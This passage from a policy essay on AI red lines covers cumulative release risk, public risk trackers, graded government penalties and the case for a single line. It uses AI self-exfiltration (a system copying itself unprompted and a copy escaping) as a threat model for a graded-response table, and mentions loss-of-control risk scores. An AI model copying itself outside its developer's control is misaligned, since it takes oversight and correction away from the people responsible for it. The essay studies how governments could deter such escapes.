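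Tse and colleagues also warn that small risks add up. If each of ten releases carries an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent, even if every release looked acceptable by itself. Two lines for individual models can't prevent this, so Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the thresholds should move.

These frameworks do little for the deterrent job, because developers apply the red lines to themselves.

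### Public trackers and graded responses

A public tracker can show how close AI models are to a line before anyone crosses it. Concordia AI runs one that covers 15 developers and four kinds of risk. In its first findings, published as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk score that any model had reached had risen over the previous year, by amounts ranging from 17 percent for chemical risks to 50 percent for loss of control.

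In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in a headline that risk scores had risen "severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". Concordia AI had launched a new version of its tracker less than a month earlier, so before treating the rise as an alarm, readers would need to know how much of it came from the models and how much from any changes in the scoring.

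A score is also hard to interpret without a line. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for 78 models, gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7 percent chance of failing to block a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A voter can compare the two numbers but can't tell whether either is acceptable unless someone has set a limit.

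Both trackers cover only released models, so they can miss the most capable ones. In July, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) advised OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one. If the authorities then published those notices, a tracker could cover internal models too. Companies would also learn which thresholds their rivals' models had crossed, which would help them coordinate.

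Governments can make their threats more believable by agreeing on a series of responses in advance. If they are much more likely to impose a smaller penalty than a larger one, the smaller penalty can deter more. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion costs a company $1 billion on average. An 80 percent chance of losing $3 billion costs it $2.4 billion on average, enough to outweigh a $2 billion gain.

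The American outline would base its levels on existing ones for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Government agencies would have six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each requires. For the stray copy, a graded plan could look like this:

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| A system copies itself unprompted in a closed test | The company reports it, and officials publish the finding |
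| A copy gets out and the company reports it | The company shuts the system down and can't buy chips until it passes an inspection |
| A copy gets out and the company hides it | The company can't buy chips for a year |

A graded plan gives companies less reason to hide a crossing, but it also lets a minister who wants to spare a company call a serious crossing a minor one. Companies may also start to treat a small penalty as a fee. The plan therefore needs an independent body to decide which response applies, and a rule that repeated crossings lead to heavier responses.

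### The case for one simple line

More levels make a line harder to remember and easier to argue about. A voter can understand "no copies outside" without knowing about tests or hazard levels. Three levels create more boundaries where a company can dispute the facts, and each dispute delays the response. Extra details can also hinder agreement, as they did in Schelling's tax puzzle.

A lower level can also look like permission. If yellow means "continue with more safeguards", companies may treat everything short of red as safe and go as close to red as they can. For human control of nuclear weapons, a yellow zone that allowed a little automation would add an exception to a limit that is easy to agree on because it has none.

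Two levels don't help much if AI progress can pass both in one step. A developer might finish one training run with a model below the yellow line and the next with a model above the red one. In that case, a single line set well short of the danger gives more protection, because the yellow line would give no advance warning.

One line is probably better for an act that has a clear boundary and that few people have a good reason to commit. Escaped copies nearly fit this description. Governments could keep "no copies outside" as the only public red line and still require companies to report what happens in tests, without giving those reports a colour or level.

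Automated AI research is a worse fit for a single line because it grows gradually and companies profit from each step. Any one line would come too early for ministers to enforce or too late for the public to prepare. Two levels would at least allow a warning while there is still a decision to make, but someone would have to set both, and companies would dispute both.
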